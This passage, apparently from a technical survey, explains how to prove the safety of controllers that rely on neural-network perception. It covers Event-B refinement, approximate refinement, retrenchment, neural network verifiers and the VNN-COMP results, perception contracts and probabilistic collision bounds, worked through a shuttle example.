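where Aᵢ(s, p) is the set of states the action can lead to and I is the set of safe states. In other words, one action must be safe in every state that might be the true one. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the resulting machine then preserves the original safety invariant. They prove a similar theorem for the action-preserving method.

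In their case study, an energy-saving rule limits temperature changes to four degrees while the water is in the safe range. They left the sensor error as a parameter, Δ, and calculated how large it could be. The action-preserving method tolerates errors of up to two degrees. If the sensor reads 30 − Δ, the true temperature could be as low as 30 − 2Δ or as high as 30. The water needs at least 2Δ degrees of heating in the first case, but the rule allows at most four in the second, so Δ cannot exceed 2. The action-repurposing method ignores the rule in ambiguous cases and tolerates errors of up to five degrees. The limit is five because the possible temperatures span 2Δ degrees and the safe range is ten degrees wide. A buyer could use these limits to choose between a cheap sensor and an accurate one.

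The same method produces M3 from M1. With M3's tolerance, a reading above 14 means the distance is above 10, where *advance* is the right event. Readings of 14 or less can come from distances on either side of 10. Advancing and halting lead to different distances, so the action-preserving method fails. Halting is safe at every distance, so the action-repurposing method assigns *halt* to all readings up to 14. For the same reason, the shuttle can tolerate any error by stopping earlier. The pool can tolerate only a limited error because its temperature can drift out of range by itself, and doing nothing would leave it there.

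Kobayashi and colleagues point out that even the action-preserving method does not produce a refinement in Event-B's sense, because the new events need not have stronger guards than the old ones. Their two theorems instead establish the safety invariant directly, and both take ε as given. According to *Transformation of controller software for ensuring safe behavior under perceptual uncertainty* (National Institute of Informatics, 2021), the degree of uncertainty is hard to estimate because it depends on where the system operates and conditions such as fog. For a temperature sensor, a data sheet may provide a usable figure. For the shuttle's network, specifying ε means specifying which distances could produce each reading, and that again depends on cam.

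### Approximate refinement

An engineer with many proofs about M1 may want to reuse them instead of starting again from M0. This requires a relation between the two machines that tolerates small differences. In *Correct-by-Construction Design of Hybrid Systems Based on Refinement and Proof*, Dupont (2021) adds such a relation to Event-B, mainly so that engineers can replace one system of equations with a simpler one that gives nearly the same results. One of the case studies is an inverted pendulum with linearised equations. For numbers, the basic definition is

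x ≈δ y ⟺ |x − y| ≤ δ.

With δ = 0 this is ordinary equality. If x is within δ₁ of y and y is within δ₂ of z, then x is within δ₁ + δ₂ of z, so error bounds add up over successive approximations. If the network can be wrong by four metres and a later processing step by one more, *advance* needs a reading above 15.

Dupont also defines two operations on sets. Expanding a set A by δ adds every point within δ of it. Shrinking A by δ keeps only the points that are more than δ away from everything outside:

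shrink(A, δ) = { x ∈ A | |x − y| > δ for every y outside A }.

If x is in the shrunken set and y is within δ of x, then y must be in A. The shuttle can safely advance from distances of 11, 12, 13 and so on. Shrinking this set by four removes 11 to 14, which gives the guard e > 14.

With an approximate gluing invariant, M1 and M3 can almost be connected by ordinary refinement. The obstacle is M1's *halt*, which does not allow the shuttle to stop at 14 metres. Suppose the engineer removes the condition e ≤ 10 from that event and calls M3's reading r, to distinguish it from M1's exact reading e. The gluing invariant becomes

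ph = act ⇒ r ≤ e + 4.

If r is above 14, e is above 10, so guard strengthening holds for *advance*. The invariant d ≥ 1 still holds because only the reading is approximate, and both machines use the same true distance. When the approximation affects the quantity that has to be safe, the original invariant needs an extra condition. If the abstract machine keeps x in A, the concrete value y is guaranteed only to be in the expanded set. To keep y in A, the engineer has to prove that x stays in the shrunken set.

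A large error bound can disable events. Dupont describes a design in which two controllers each rely on an estimate of the part of the system that the other controls. If the error bound on these estimates is too large, the only guard that satisfies guard strengthening may be "false", so the event never occurs. Similarly, if a shuttle's camera readings never exceed 50 metres and a tolerance of 40 metres requires a reading above 50, the shuttle would never move.

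### Conformance up to ε

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, define an approximate relation specifically for replacing a conventional component with a network. They work in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software, which describes behaviour as sequences of inputs and outputs. Here ε is a number, the largest permitted error. Their definition amounts to

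N conf(ε) B ⟺ B_ε ⊑ N,

where ⊑ means "is refined by" and B_ε is the specification B with each output value free to vary by up to ε. Inputs must still match exactly. They also prove that conformance combines with ordinary refinement:

A ⊑ B and N conf(ε) B ⟹ N conf(ε) A.

An engineer can therefore refine a specification in the usual way and bring in the network at the last step, without increasing the error bound.

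Attala and colleagues' example is the balance controller of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must keep itself upright. The conventional component multiplies each of its two inputs by a constant and adds the results. They replaced it with a small neural network that has the same inputs and output. They had proved that, with certain settings, the conventional version makes both motor speeds equal to the measured angle multiplied by a constant. For the network version, this holds only if a tolerance on the speeds is acceptable.

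This kind of replacement therefore does not preserve an exact equation about outputs, but it can preserve an upper limit if the specification leaves a margin. For example, if the specification keeps an output at or below 100 − ε, a conforming network keeps it at or below 100.

Invariants about other parts of the system need a separate proof. A reading of 14 at 10 metres is within four metres of the reading M1 requires, so it would conform with ε = 4. But with M1's guard, the shuttle then advances to 0 instead of halting at 10, so a four-metre error in the reading causes a ten-metre error in the distance. The invariant still holds if the engineer proves that the rest of the machine is safe for every output within ε. The proof of M3 does this for readings up to four metres too high.

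The Segway network's task is also much easier to specify. The conventional component computes its output from the same two numbers the network receives, so a tool can compare the two functions directly. M1's *sense* returns d, which is not computed from the image, so a tool cannot compare *sense* with f this way.

### When the error grows

A fixed tolerance works as a gluing invariant only if each step preserves it. M3 has no difficulty here because each new reading replaces the old one and its error. Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step*, give an example in which the error does build up. They compare a train whose deceleration increases smoothly until it stops with one whose digital controller increases the deceleration in N equal steps. If both start at speed V and take time T to stop, their stopping distances are

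smooth: ⅔VT  stepped: ⅔VT · (1 − 1/(4N)).

A train that takes 30 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second travels 400 metres under smooth braking, but about 397 metres if the braking is modelled in 30 one-second steps. The gap between the two positions grows throughout the braking. The positions therefore always stay within four metres of each other, but an inductive proof of that tolerance would fail, because knowing only that they are within four metres before a step is not enough to show that they are within four metres after it.

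Sometimes a tolerance that grows with the number of steps solves the problem. For example, if a shuttle used its camera once and then subtracted ten metres for each advance, the specification could allow a larger margin after each step. Banach and colleagues instead turned to retrenchment, a looser relation than refinement.

### Retrenchment

Banach and Poppleton (1998), in *Retrenchment*, introduced the relation for the B method. It allows a step to end with the gluing invariant false, provided that a condition stated in advance, the concession, is true instead. The definition in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) differs from refinement in two places. Without inputs and outputs, and in the notation used earlier for proof obligations, the two conditions are:

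```
refinement     J(v,w), R(w,w′)          ⊢  ∃v′ · Q(v,v′) ∧ J(v′,w′)
retrenchment   J(v,w), P(v,w), R(w,w′)  ⊢  ∃v′ · Q(v,v′) ∧ (J(v′,w′) ∨ C(v,w,v′,w′))
```

J is the gluing invariant, and Q and R describe complete steps of the abstract and concrete machines, including their guards. The "within" relation P limits the cases the engineer has to consider, and C is the concession. *Refining interfaces* (2009) explains that, in the B method, a retrenchment puts the relation between the two machines in a separate clause called RETRIEVES. The INVARIANT clause then covers only the concrete variables.

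Banach, Poppleton and colleagues illustrate the definition with an abstract collection of numbers that has no size limit and a concrete list that holds at most ten. Adding an eleventh number puts the concrete machine in an overflow state, while the abstract machine adds the number. The two no longer match, but the concession describes this situation, so the obligation holds. But the abstract machine has no step that corresponds to removing a number from an empty list, so the engineer has to use P to exclude that case.

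How much a retrenchment establishes depends on P and C. If C is always false, P requires only that inputs match, and the outputs also match, the relation reduces to refinement. If C is always true wherever the abstract machine can take a step, or P is always false, the obligation is trivial and shows nothing useful about how the machines are related. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues therefore insist that developers check each retrenchment against the application.

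Even a careful retrenchment can be too weak to use. For the braking train, the 2011 paper bounds the gap between the two stopping points by an expression containing the factor e^T, with T in seconds. In the example above, the bound is about 14 trillion metres, although the actual gap is about three metres. Banach and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is crude, and smaller time steps reduce it, but an engineer could not use it to decide where the train should start braking.

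The shuttle example shows why retrenchment alone does not preserve a safety invariant. M1 has an exact reading e, and a second machine is the same except that its reading r comes from the network. The gluing invariant requires r = e in the act phase, and the concession for *sense* is r ≤ e + 4. If r never exceeds the true distance by more than four metres, every retrenchment obligation holds. At 10 metres the network may return 14, which the concession allows. Because 14 is above 10, the next event is *advance*, which takes the shuttle to 0. The obligation for *advance* does not cover this step, because it assumes r = e beforehand.

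Banach, Poppleton and colleagues recognise the general problem that, after a concession, the concrete machine may take steps that match nothing in the abstract one, so the usual induction over steps fails. They suggest other uses for the relation, including the automatic construction of fault trees, which are diagrams of how faults combine to cause a failure. A retrenchment between an ideal shuttle and one with a faulty sensor could help build such a tree.

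To recover d ≥ 1, the engineer has to prove that every step remains safe even after a concession. The direct way is to add r ≤ d + 4 to the gluing invariant and raise the guard of *advance* to 14. The resulting model, M3, can be proved from M0 without the retrenchment.

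## Can the network be shown to meet the weakened specification on every input?

M3 keeps the shuttle safe if the network never overestimates the distance by more than four metres, whatever image the camera takes. Testing can only sample those images. Programs called neural network verifiers can prove that a network's output stays within a bound for every image in a set, even an infinite one. But they need an exact description of the set, and M3's condition covers every image that shows a given distance. Verifiers can now handle some very large networks, so the harder problem is describing that set.

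### How a verifier works

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its input is an image with two pixels, p and q, each with brightness between 0 and 1. The network contains two ReLUs, which are max(0, ·) operations.

```
z      = 2p − 2q
h₁     = max(0, z)
h₂     = max(0, z − 1)
output = 10 + 3h₁ − 3h₂
```

If every such image shows an obstacle at 10 metres, M3 allows readings up to 14. The verifier then has to prove that the output is at most 14 for all values of p and q.

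The simplest method passes ranges through the layers. Here z lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The output would be largest with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, which gives a bound of 16. This bound is too loose, because h₁ is 2 only when z is 2, and then h₂ is 1, not 0.

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on z. For z between −2 and 2, h₁ never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2, and h₂ never falls below the line (z − 1)/2. Therefore

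output ≤ 10 + 3(z + 2)/2 − 3(z − 1)/2 = 14.5.

This is still above 14, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases:

- If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z and h₂ is at least z − 1, so the output is at most 10 + 3z − 3(z − 1) = 13.
- If z ≤ 0, then h₁ and h₂ are both 0 and the output is 10.

Both cases stay below 14, which completes the proof. If the bound for either case had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that case again. This procedure, called branch and bound, avoids checking most of the 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU cases individually when the bounds are tight, because one bound can cover many combinations at once.

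If the requirement were an output of at most 12, the verifier would find a counterexample, such as p = 1 and q = 0, where the output is 13. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The verifier may also run out of time before reaching an answer.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

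In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of 3,373 statements and refuted 1,182, settling 94 per cent within the time limits. Its results varied widely between types of network.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
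| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs, mostly with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every statement about the largest network, though some of those statements covered changes to only one pixel. It neither proved nor disproved 77 statements about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller, whose operations are harder to bound.

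Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created with the coding agent Claude Code over two months, came second. It settled 3,108 statements, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

### Local robustness is not a perception contract

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a chosen image do not change the network's answer. A classifier f is locally robust at an image p with radius ε if

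|iₖ − pₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel k ⟹ f(i) = f(p).

For a network that estimates distance, the conclusion would be that f(i) and f(p) differ by no more than some tolerance. For the transformers in the table, ε was 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

This property compares the network's answer at p only with its answers for nearby images, so it can hold even if the answer at p is wrong. Southtown's network wrongly returns 15 for the image q at 10 metres, but it would still be robust at q if it also returned 15 for every image close to q.

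An engineer can fix this by using the measured distance instead of f(p) and proving that f(i) ≤ 14 for every image i close to q. The proof would fail for this network, as it should. But even a successful proof would cover only images close to one photograph. Rain, or a red box instead of a grey one, changes thousands of pixels by much more than 1/255, even though the distance is still 10 metres.

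Verifying a network is demanding even for tiny camera movements. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP problem set, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 statements and refuted 6. These movements are far smaller than those of the shuttle's camera, which moves ten metres between readings.

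Networks trained for local robustness also lack it around many inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a state-of-the-art classifier of small photographs that labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness with ε = 2/255 for only 66.0 per cent. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 per cent.

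### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail. A verifier's proof holds against any such change that keeps the image in the verified set. If f(i) ≤ 14 for every image within 1/255 of a photograph, no change within that limit can produce a reading of 15, however much the attacker knows about the network. An error rate measured on ordinary images doesn't give this guarantee, because the attacker searches for the images on which the network fails.

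The proof does not cover an attacker who can produce inputs outside the set. A sticker on the obstacle, for example, changes a few hundred pixels completely. The engineer could define another set, in which the pixels of one patch take any value, but a proof for that set would cover only stickers in that patch. An attacker could also change the street without changing the pixels, for example by replacing a familiar box with a smaller copy that looks the same from closer up.

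### Three ways to supply the missing images

Engineers have substituted three kinds of set for the unknown relation cam between distances and images.

A mathematical camera model computes the image from a description of the scene. In the simplest version, a box of height H metres at a distance of d metres appears F·H/d pixels high, where F depends on the lens. With F = 1,000, a box 1.5 metres high appears 100 pixels high at 15 metres, and so does a one-metre box at 10 metres. If the engineer writes H = 1.5 into the model, the verifier may prove that the network's readings are safe, but the proof would apply in Northtown and not in Southtown.

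In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) discuss a study of automated aircraft landing that used camera geometry in this way. They say its method gives strong guarantees, but took expertise to build and works only for that application.

A learned image generator replaces the formula with another neural network. One set of problems in VNN-COMP resembles the shuttle's situation. Its generator takes a distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and returns an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimated distance is close to the input distance. These combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and each statement to be proved covers only a small range of inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved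 8 of the 21 statements and refuted 12.

Another set joins a generator to a controller for taxiing aircraft, with four inputs in all. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 statements in this set, which concern whether the controller stays close to a simpler approximation.

Such proofs hold for the generator's images. To apply them to a street, the engineer must assume that the generator can produce every image the camera could take, and at the right distance. But the generator, like the perception network, learned from a finite sample. In the distance problems, the same training process produced both the generator and the estimator, so they could agree with each other and both be wrong about real distances.

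The last option is to use real photographs with known distances, plus every image made by disturbing one of them in a way of a stated kind and size, such as a shift in brightness or a small turn of the camera. This requires no theory of how images arise, but it assumes that every image in service is one of the photographs with a permitted disturbance. That is hard to believe of a public street but might be reasonable for a fixed camera in a factory.

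### Computing what the controller needs

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the requirement on perception from the safety of the whole system. They leave the network and the camera out of the analysis and compute the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the rest of the system safe. The whole system is safe exactly when perception satisfies this assumption, so any stronger requirement is stricter than necessary.

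For the shuttle with M3's guard, the calculation is short. Let the reading take any value at any distance, and mark a collision as an error. Then work backwards. A collision happens when *advance* occurs at 10 metres or less, and *advance* occurs whenever the reading is above 14. The only readings to forbid are therefore those above 14 at 10 metres or less:

d ≤ 10 ⟹ e ≤ 14.

M3 required e ≤ d + 4 at every distance, which is stronger than the weakened specification. It ruled out a reading of 60 at 34 metres, although the shuttle can safely advance there, and a reading of 14 at 3 metres, although the shuttle would halt. Guard strengthening needs only the weakened specification, under which a reading above 14 means that the distance is more than 10 metres.

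Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this calculation for systems with finitely many states. Their algorithm traces errors back through every step that perception cannot prevent, then forbids the estimates that lead to them. The result applies to any camera and any surroundings. They note that an existing method for camera-steered vehicles covers only one scene and one camera.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers divided the positions and headings into three bands each, and let the controller steer left, right or straight ahead. The system was safe when perception was perfect.

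The assumption allows many wrong estimates. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, any estimate that makes the controller turn left is acceptable. Three of the nine possible estimates do this, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the middle band.

Software on board an aircraft cannot access the aircraft's true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a stricter assumption about the estimates alone, which the software could check. This assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and the aircraft's movements. With 101 position bands, those counts rose to 301 and 92,709, and the assumption took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

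They did not prove that TaxiNet satisfies either assumption, and they consider such a proof infeasible. Their measurements suggest that it would fail. They ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often each true state led to each estimate. In one set of results, the network estimated the aircraft's position correctly 60 per cent of the time when it was in the right-hand band, and its heading correctly 52 per cent of the time when it was pointing right. If the two errors are independent, as their calculation assumes, about a quarter of the estimates in the example above would be unacceptable.

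### The same aircraft in bright and dark conditions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet again but calculated the probability of an error, because an assumption of this kind cannot show how dangerous the system is when the network violates it. They also separated the images by lighting, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones.

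They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps. In the cases below, the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
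| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and much too low for one that taxis only in the dark. The network is the same in every row, as it was in the two towns.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. Let φ be a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions and headings. Suppose that, whenever φ holds at the start of a period, the probability of an error during it is at most ε and φ holds again afterwards if no error has occurred. If this is true for every kind of lighting, the probability of an error over k periods is at most

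1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ serves as an invariant, and the rule is an induction over periods. With ε = 0.05, the bound for ten periods is 40 per cent.

### Contracts learned from data

Li and colleagues define a perception contract as a function M that gives a set of permitted readings for each true state. The contract must satisfy both conformance and correctness. Conformance requires every reading the network can produce to lie in the permitted set. Correctness requires the system to be safe whichever permitted readings perception returns. M3 is such a contract, with the whole numbers from 0 to d + 4 as the permitted readings, and its refinement proof establishes correctness.

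Their method learns the permitted sets from measurements. It samples states and environments, runs the network on them, and fits a typical reading for each state. It then fits a margin around that reading, wide enough to include a chosen share of the samples. To bound the gap between the share p̂ in the sample and the true share p, they use Hoeffding's inequality. For n samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

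p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.001, this takes about 34,500 samples. The inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, so strictly speaking, an engineer should check the finished contract on new samples. Even then, the result concerns only the share of cases, drawn from the same distribution as the samples, in which the network meets the contract, whereas conformance requires the network to meet it in every case.

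A contract wide enough to fit the data may be too wide to prove safety. If so, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and tries again until it proves safety or finds a counterexample. Li and colleagues applied it to a racing drone and to a vision-based landing system that guides an aircraft to the runway from 2,300 metres away. The algorithm identified potentially unsafe conditions, such as a low sun. Li and colleagues describe both perception systems as far beyond what network verifiers could handle. Verifiers have since improved, but these systems also contain conventional image processing and filtering, which network-only verifiers do not cover.

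A vehicle in service has only the reading, not the true state, so it needs the contract reversed, to map each reading to the states that could have produced it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn this mapping and have the controller act on the most dangerous of those states. They tested the correction on a simulated car following another vehicle, in 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe. It prevented the violation in 33. They link the other 12 to the learned contract not conforming to the network's behaviour. The corrected scenarios took 2.8 per cent longer on average, so the car did not stay safe simply by stopping.

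### Bringing the result into Event-B

A verifier's result can enter an Event-B development as an axiom with a proof behind it. Let B be a set of images that the verifier can work with, such as all images whose pixels lie within given ranges. The context for a machine M4 then needs two statements about the network f and the relation cam:

```
axm1   ∀i ·   i ∈ B  ⇒  f(i) ≤ 14
axm2   ∀x,i · (x,i) ∈ cam  ∧  x ≤ 10  ⇒  i ∈ B

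machine M4 refines M0
  gluing invariant   ph = act  ∧  d ≤ 10  ⇒  e ≤ 14
  event sense        any   img
                     when  ph = sense  and  (d,img) ∈ cam
                     then  e := f(img),  ph := act
  other events as in M3
```

When *sense* occurs at 10 metres or less, axm2 implies that the image is in B, and axm1 then implies that the reading is at most 14. The gluing invariant therefore holds, and guard strengthening for *advance* follows from it. Rodin can discharge both obligations without reasoning about the network's internal arithmetic.

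The verifier proves axm1. The other axiom, axm2, is a claim about cameras and streets, and should include the assumption behind the camera model, the generator or the disturbances. Many safety arguments never state such a claim. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on cyber-physical systems, found that assumptions about perception accompany safety guarantees less often than they accompany guarantees of feasibility or performance. The survey suggests that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted.

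axm1 is true of the shuttle only if f is the same function in the verifier, in Event-B and in the vehicle. Several details can make the three differ.

**Number formats.** Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the shuttle's computer rounds after every operation. Suppose a verifier proves that the network's raw output is at most 14.49999, which rounds to 14. If rounding errors in the vehicle raise it to 14.50001, the reading becomes 15 and the shuttle advances. The engineer should therefore prove a tighter upper bound, such as 14.4, and show that the rounding errors are smaller than the 0.1 gap between that bound and 14.5. The same problem arises when VNN-COMP checks counterexamples. Its organisers run each one on a fixed version of the software and accept that borderline cases may come out differently elsewhere.

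Before the network receives an image, other software typically crops it, shrinks it and rescales its brightness. If the verifier analysed only the network, its result applies only to the processed images. The engineer must then either include the processing in f or prove separately that the processing turns every image in B into one that the verifier covered.

**Input ranges.** A network may be designed for brightness values from 0 to 1 while the camera supplies whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the vehicle's software omits the division by 255, almost every image falls outside the verified set, so the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the shuttle.

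The engineer also has to translate the statement correctly. VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, describes counterexamples, so to prove f(i) ≤ 14 the engineer has to write the condition f(i) > 14, and the verifier has to show that no image satisfies it. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, adds a formal grammar and strict types, which should make mistakes easier to catch.

Finally, the verifier can be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in 2026 and 94 for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers of that problem set had removed most of the false statements beforehand, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have verifiers produce proofs that a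 separate program can check. Until verifiers do so, axm1 depends on a large program that Rodin cannot check, so an engineer would do well to run a second verifier on the same statement.

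## What can be claimed if the error bound holds only with high probability?

Even if engineers can't prove that the network meets its contract on every image, they can measure how often it breaks the contract. Together with M3's refinement proof, that measurement gives an upper limit on the probability of a collision. The chance comes from variation in the obstacles, light and weather on the street, because the network always produces the same reading from the same image.

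### Nondeterminism is not probability

At 10 metres, M3's event *sense* may return any of the 15 readings from 0 to 14. Event-B attaches no probabilities to them, so a network that always returned 14 at that distance would satisfy M3, as would one that returned each reading equally often. The proof has to cover every choice, as if an opponent were making it. Hallerstede and Hoang call this kind of nondeterminism demonic in *Qualitative Probabilistic Modelling in Event-B*.

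An invariant such as d ≥ 1 is either true or false in any single state, so it can't be "99.9 per cent true". The engineer likewise either proves that it is preserved or doesn't. A probability describes the many runs a shuttle might have. Induction also doesn't preserve a probability from step to step. If each step kept a safe shuttle safe with probability 0.999, a thousand steps would keep it safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

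### Probabilistic versions of Event-B

Hallerstede and Hoang added a limited form of probability to Event-B for cases where demonic choice is too pessimistic. Their example is a contest between two devices on a Firewire cable, each of which has sent the other a request to become leader. Each device picks a short or a long delay at random, and they try again if the delays match. Under demonic choice the delays could match forever, so the engineer can't prove that the contest ends. To prove that it ends with probability 1 under probabilistic choice, the engineer only has to show that some outcome decreases the variant, that the variant has an upper bound which never increases, and that there are finitely many outcomes.

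This extension requires the probabilities to be positive but never specifies their values. For invariants, it treats a probabilistic action like a nondeterministic one, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of reading 15 at 10 metres would break M3's gluing invariant. Collision, like termination, can also be shown to have probability 1 if every reading near an obstacle has at least some fixed positive chance of causing one and the shuttle keeps taking such readings forever. A claim about probable safety therefore needs a time limit.

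A refinement can replace a nondeterministic choice with a probabilistic one, because the abstract machine already allowed every outcome. Refining the probabilistic choice further is harder, because ordinary refinement may remove outcomes. If two devices each choose between a short and a long delay, for example, removing the long delay would make both pick the short one forever. The invariants would still hold, but termination would fail. Hallerstede and Hoang suggest avoiding this problem by introducing probability only in a late refinement.

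Other researchers have added probabilities to Event-B. *Towards Probabilistic Modelling in Event-B* (Tarasyuk, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2010) turns a machine into a Markov model, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, to assess reliability. Their later paper, *Integrating Stochastic Reasoning Into Event-B Development*, extends the semantics to cover the reliability and response times of systems that work in cycles. *Moving from Event-B to Probabilistic Event-B* (Aouadhi, Delahaye and Lanoix, 2017) replaces every nondeterministic choice with probabilities. It gives conditions under which a set of events almost certainly stops occurring, and describes these as a preliminary step towards refinement.

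Few tools support probabilistic reasoning in Event-B. The Event-B wiki's *Event-B Qualitative Probability User Guide* describes a Rodin plug-in for proving termination with probability 1, and the last release it lists dates from July 2017. *A Rewriting Logic Semantics and Statistical Analysis for Probabilistic Event-B* (Olarte, Rocha and Osorio, 2022) presents a tool that handles numerical probabilities. The tool translates a machine into an executable form, and a statistical model checker then simulates many runs and estimates how often a property holds. The paper's example is an aircraft's landing gear that fails to respond to 10 per cent of commands. An engineer could write a *sense* that returns d with probability 0.99999 and d + 5 otherwise. The simulation would estimate the resulting collision rate, but the engineer would need another source for the 0.99999.

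### From the refinement proof to a probability

The ordinary proof of M3 is enough to derive a bound, with no probabilistic extension. Suppose that the rest of the shuttle behaves as M3 describes and that each reading breaks the contract e ≤ d + 4 with probability at most p. Write Bᵢ for the case in which reading i breaks it. If none of the first n readings breaks the contract, the shuttle has so far followed a run of M3, and the refinement proof guarantees d ≥ 1. A collision within n readings therefore requires at least one of B₁ to Bₙ:

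```
P(collision)  ≤  P(B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ)
              ≤  P(B₁) + P(B₂) + … + P(Bₙ)
              ≤  np
```

The first inequality comes from the refinement proof. The second holds because adding the probabilities counts a run with several bad readings several times, so the sum can be too large but never too small. Neither requires the errors to be independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, the probability of a collision is at most 1 per cent. How often at least one reading breaks the contract depends on how the errors are related:

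| How the 1,000 possible errors are related | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| never two in the same run | 1% |
| independent | 0.995% |
| all in the same runs | 0.001% |

The bound would be false without the refinement proof. With M1's guard, for example, the shuttle could collide even in a run where every reading satisfies the contract.

### How small p has to be

A shuttle that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, a level that engineers associate with the most critical functions of an aircraft. The bound then requires

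p ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

To support such a figure by testing, engineers need many independent samples without a failure. If the true error rate were p, the probability of no failures in N samples would be (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np). This falls to 5 per cent when Np is about 3, so showing a rate below p with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p samples.

| Target per hour | Required p per reading | Failure-free samples |
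|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Recording the images required in the last row would take about 340,000 years at ten images a second. It would take even longer with video, because successive frames are nearly identical and don't count as independent samples. A single failure would raise the number of samples required from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

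Engineers who drove the shuttle and counted collisions would also need 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. The refinement proof therefore doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed, but it lets engineers collect that evidence as labelled images, from many cameras at once, without putting a shuttle in front of an obstacle.

### Harmless errors and changing conditions

The bound can be much too high, because it counts every broken contract as a collision, although only readings above 14 at 10 metres or less can cause one. A shuttle that starts at 95 metres takes nine readings, at 95, 85 and so on down to 15, before it reaches a distance where an error can cause a collision. If only one reading in a hundred is taken within 10 metres of an obstacle, counting only those readings reduces n by a factor of a hundred. The engineer then has to measure p on images taken at those short distances.

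The bound can also be too low if p is higher in service than in testing. Suppose one test image in a hundred shows rain, and the network fails on one rainy image in a thousand but never in dry weather. The overall p is then 10⁻⁵, which gives a bound of 1 per cent for 1,000 readings. On a rainy day p is 10⁻³, and the bound for 1,000 readings rises to 100 per cent. TaxiNet showed the same effect with bright and dark images.

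Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. Let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of images, between a set's probability in testing and its probability in service. The error rate in service is then at most p + δ. If one service image in a billion shows something that never occurred in testing, δ is at least 10⁻⁹, which is 36,000 times the p that the strictest target requires. No realistic test programme could rule out a shift that small.

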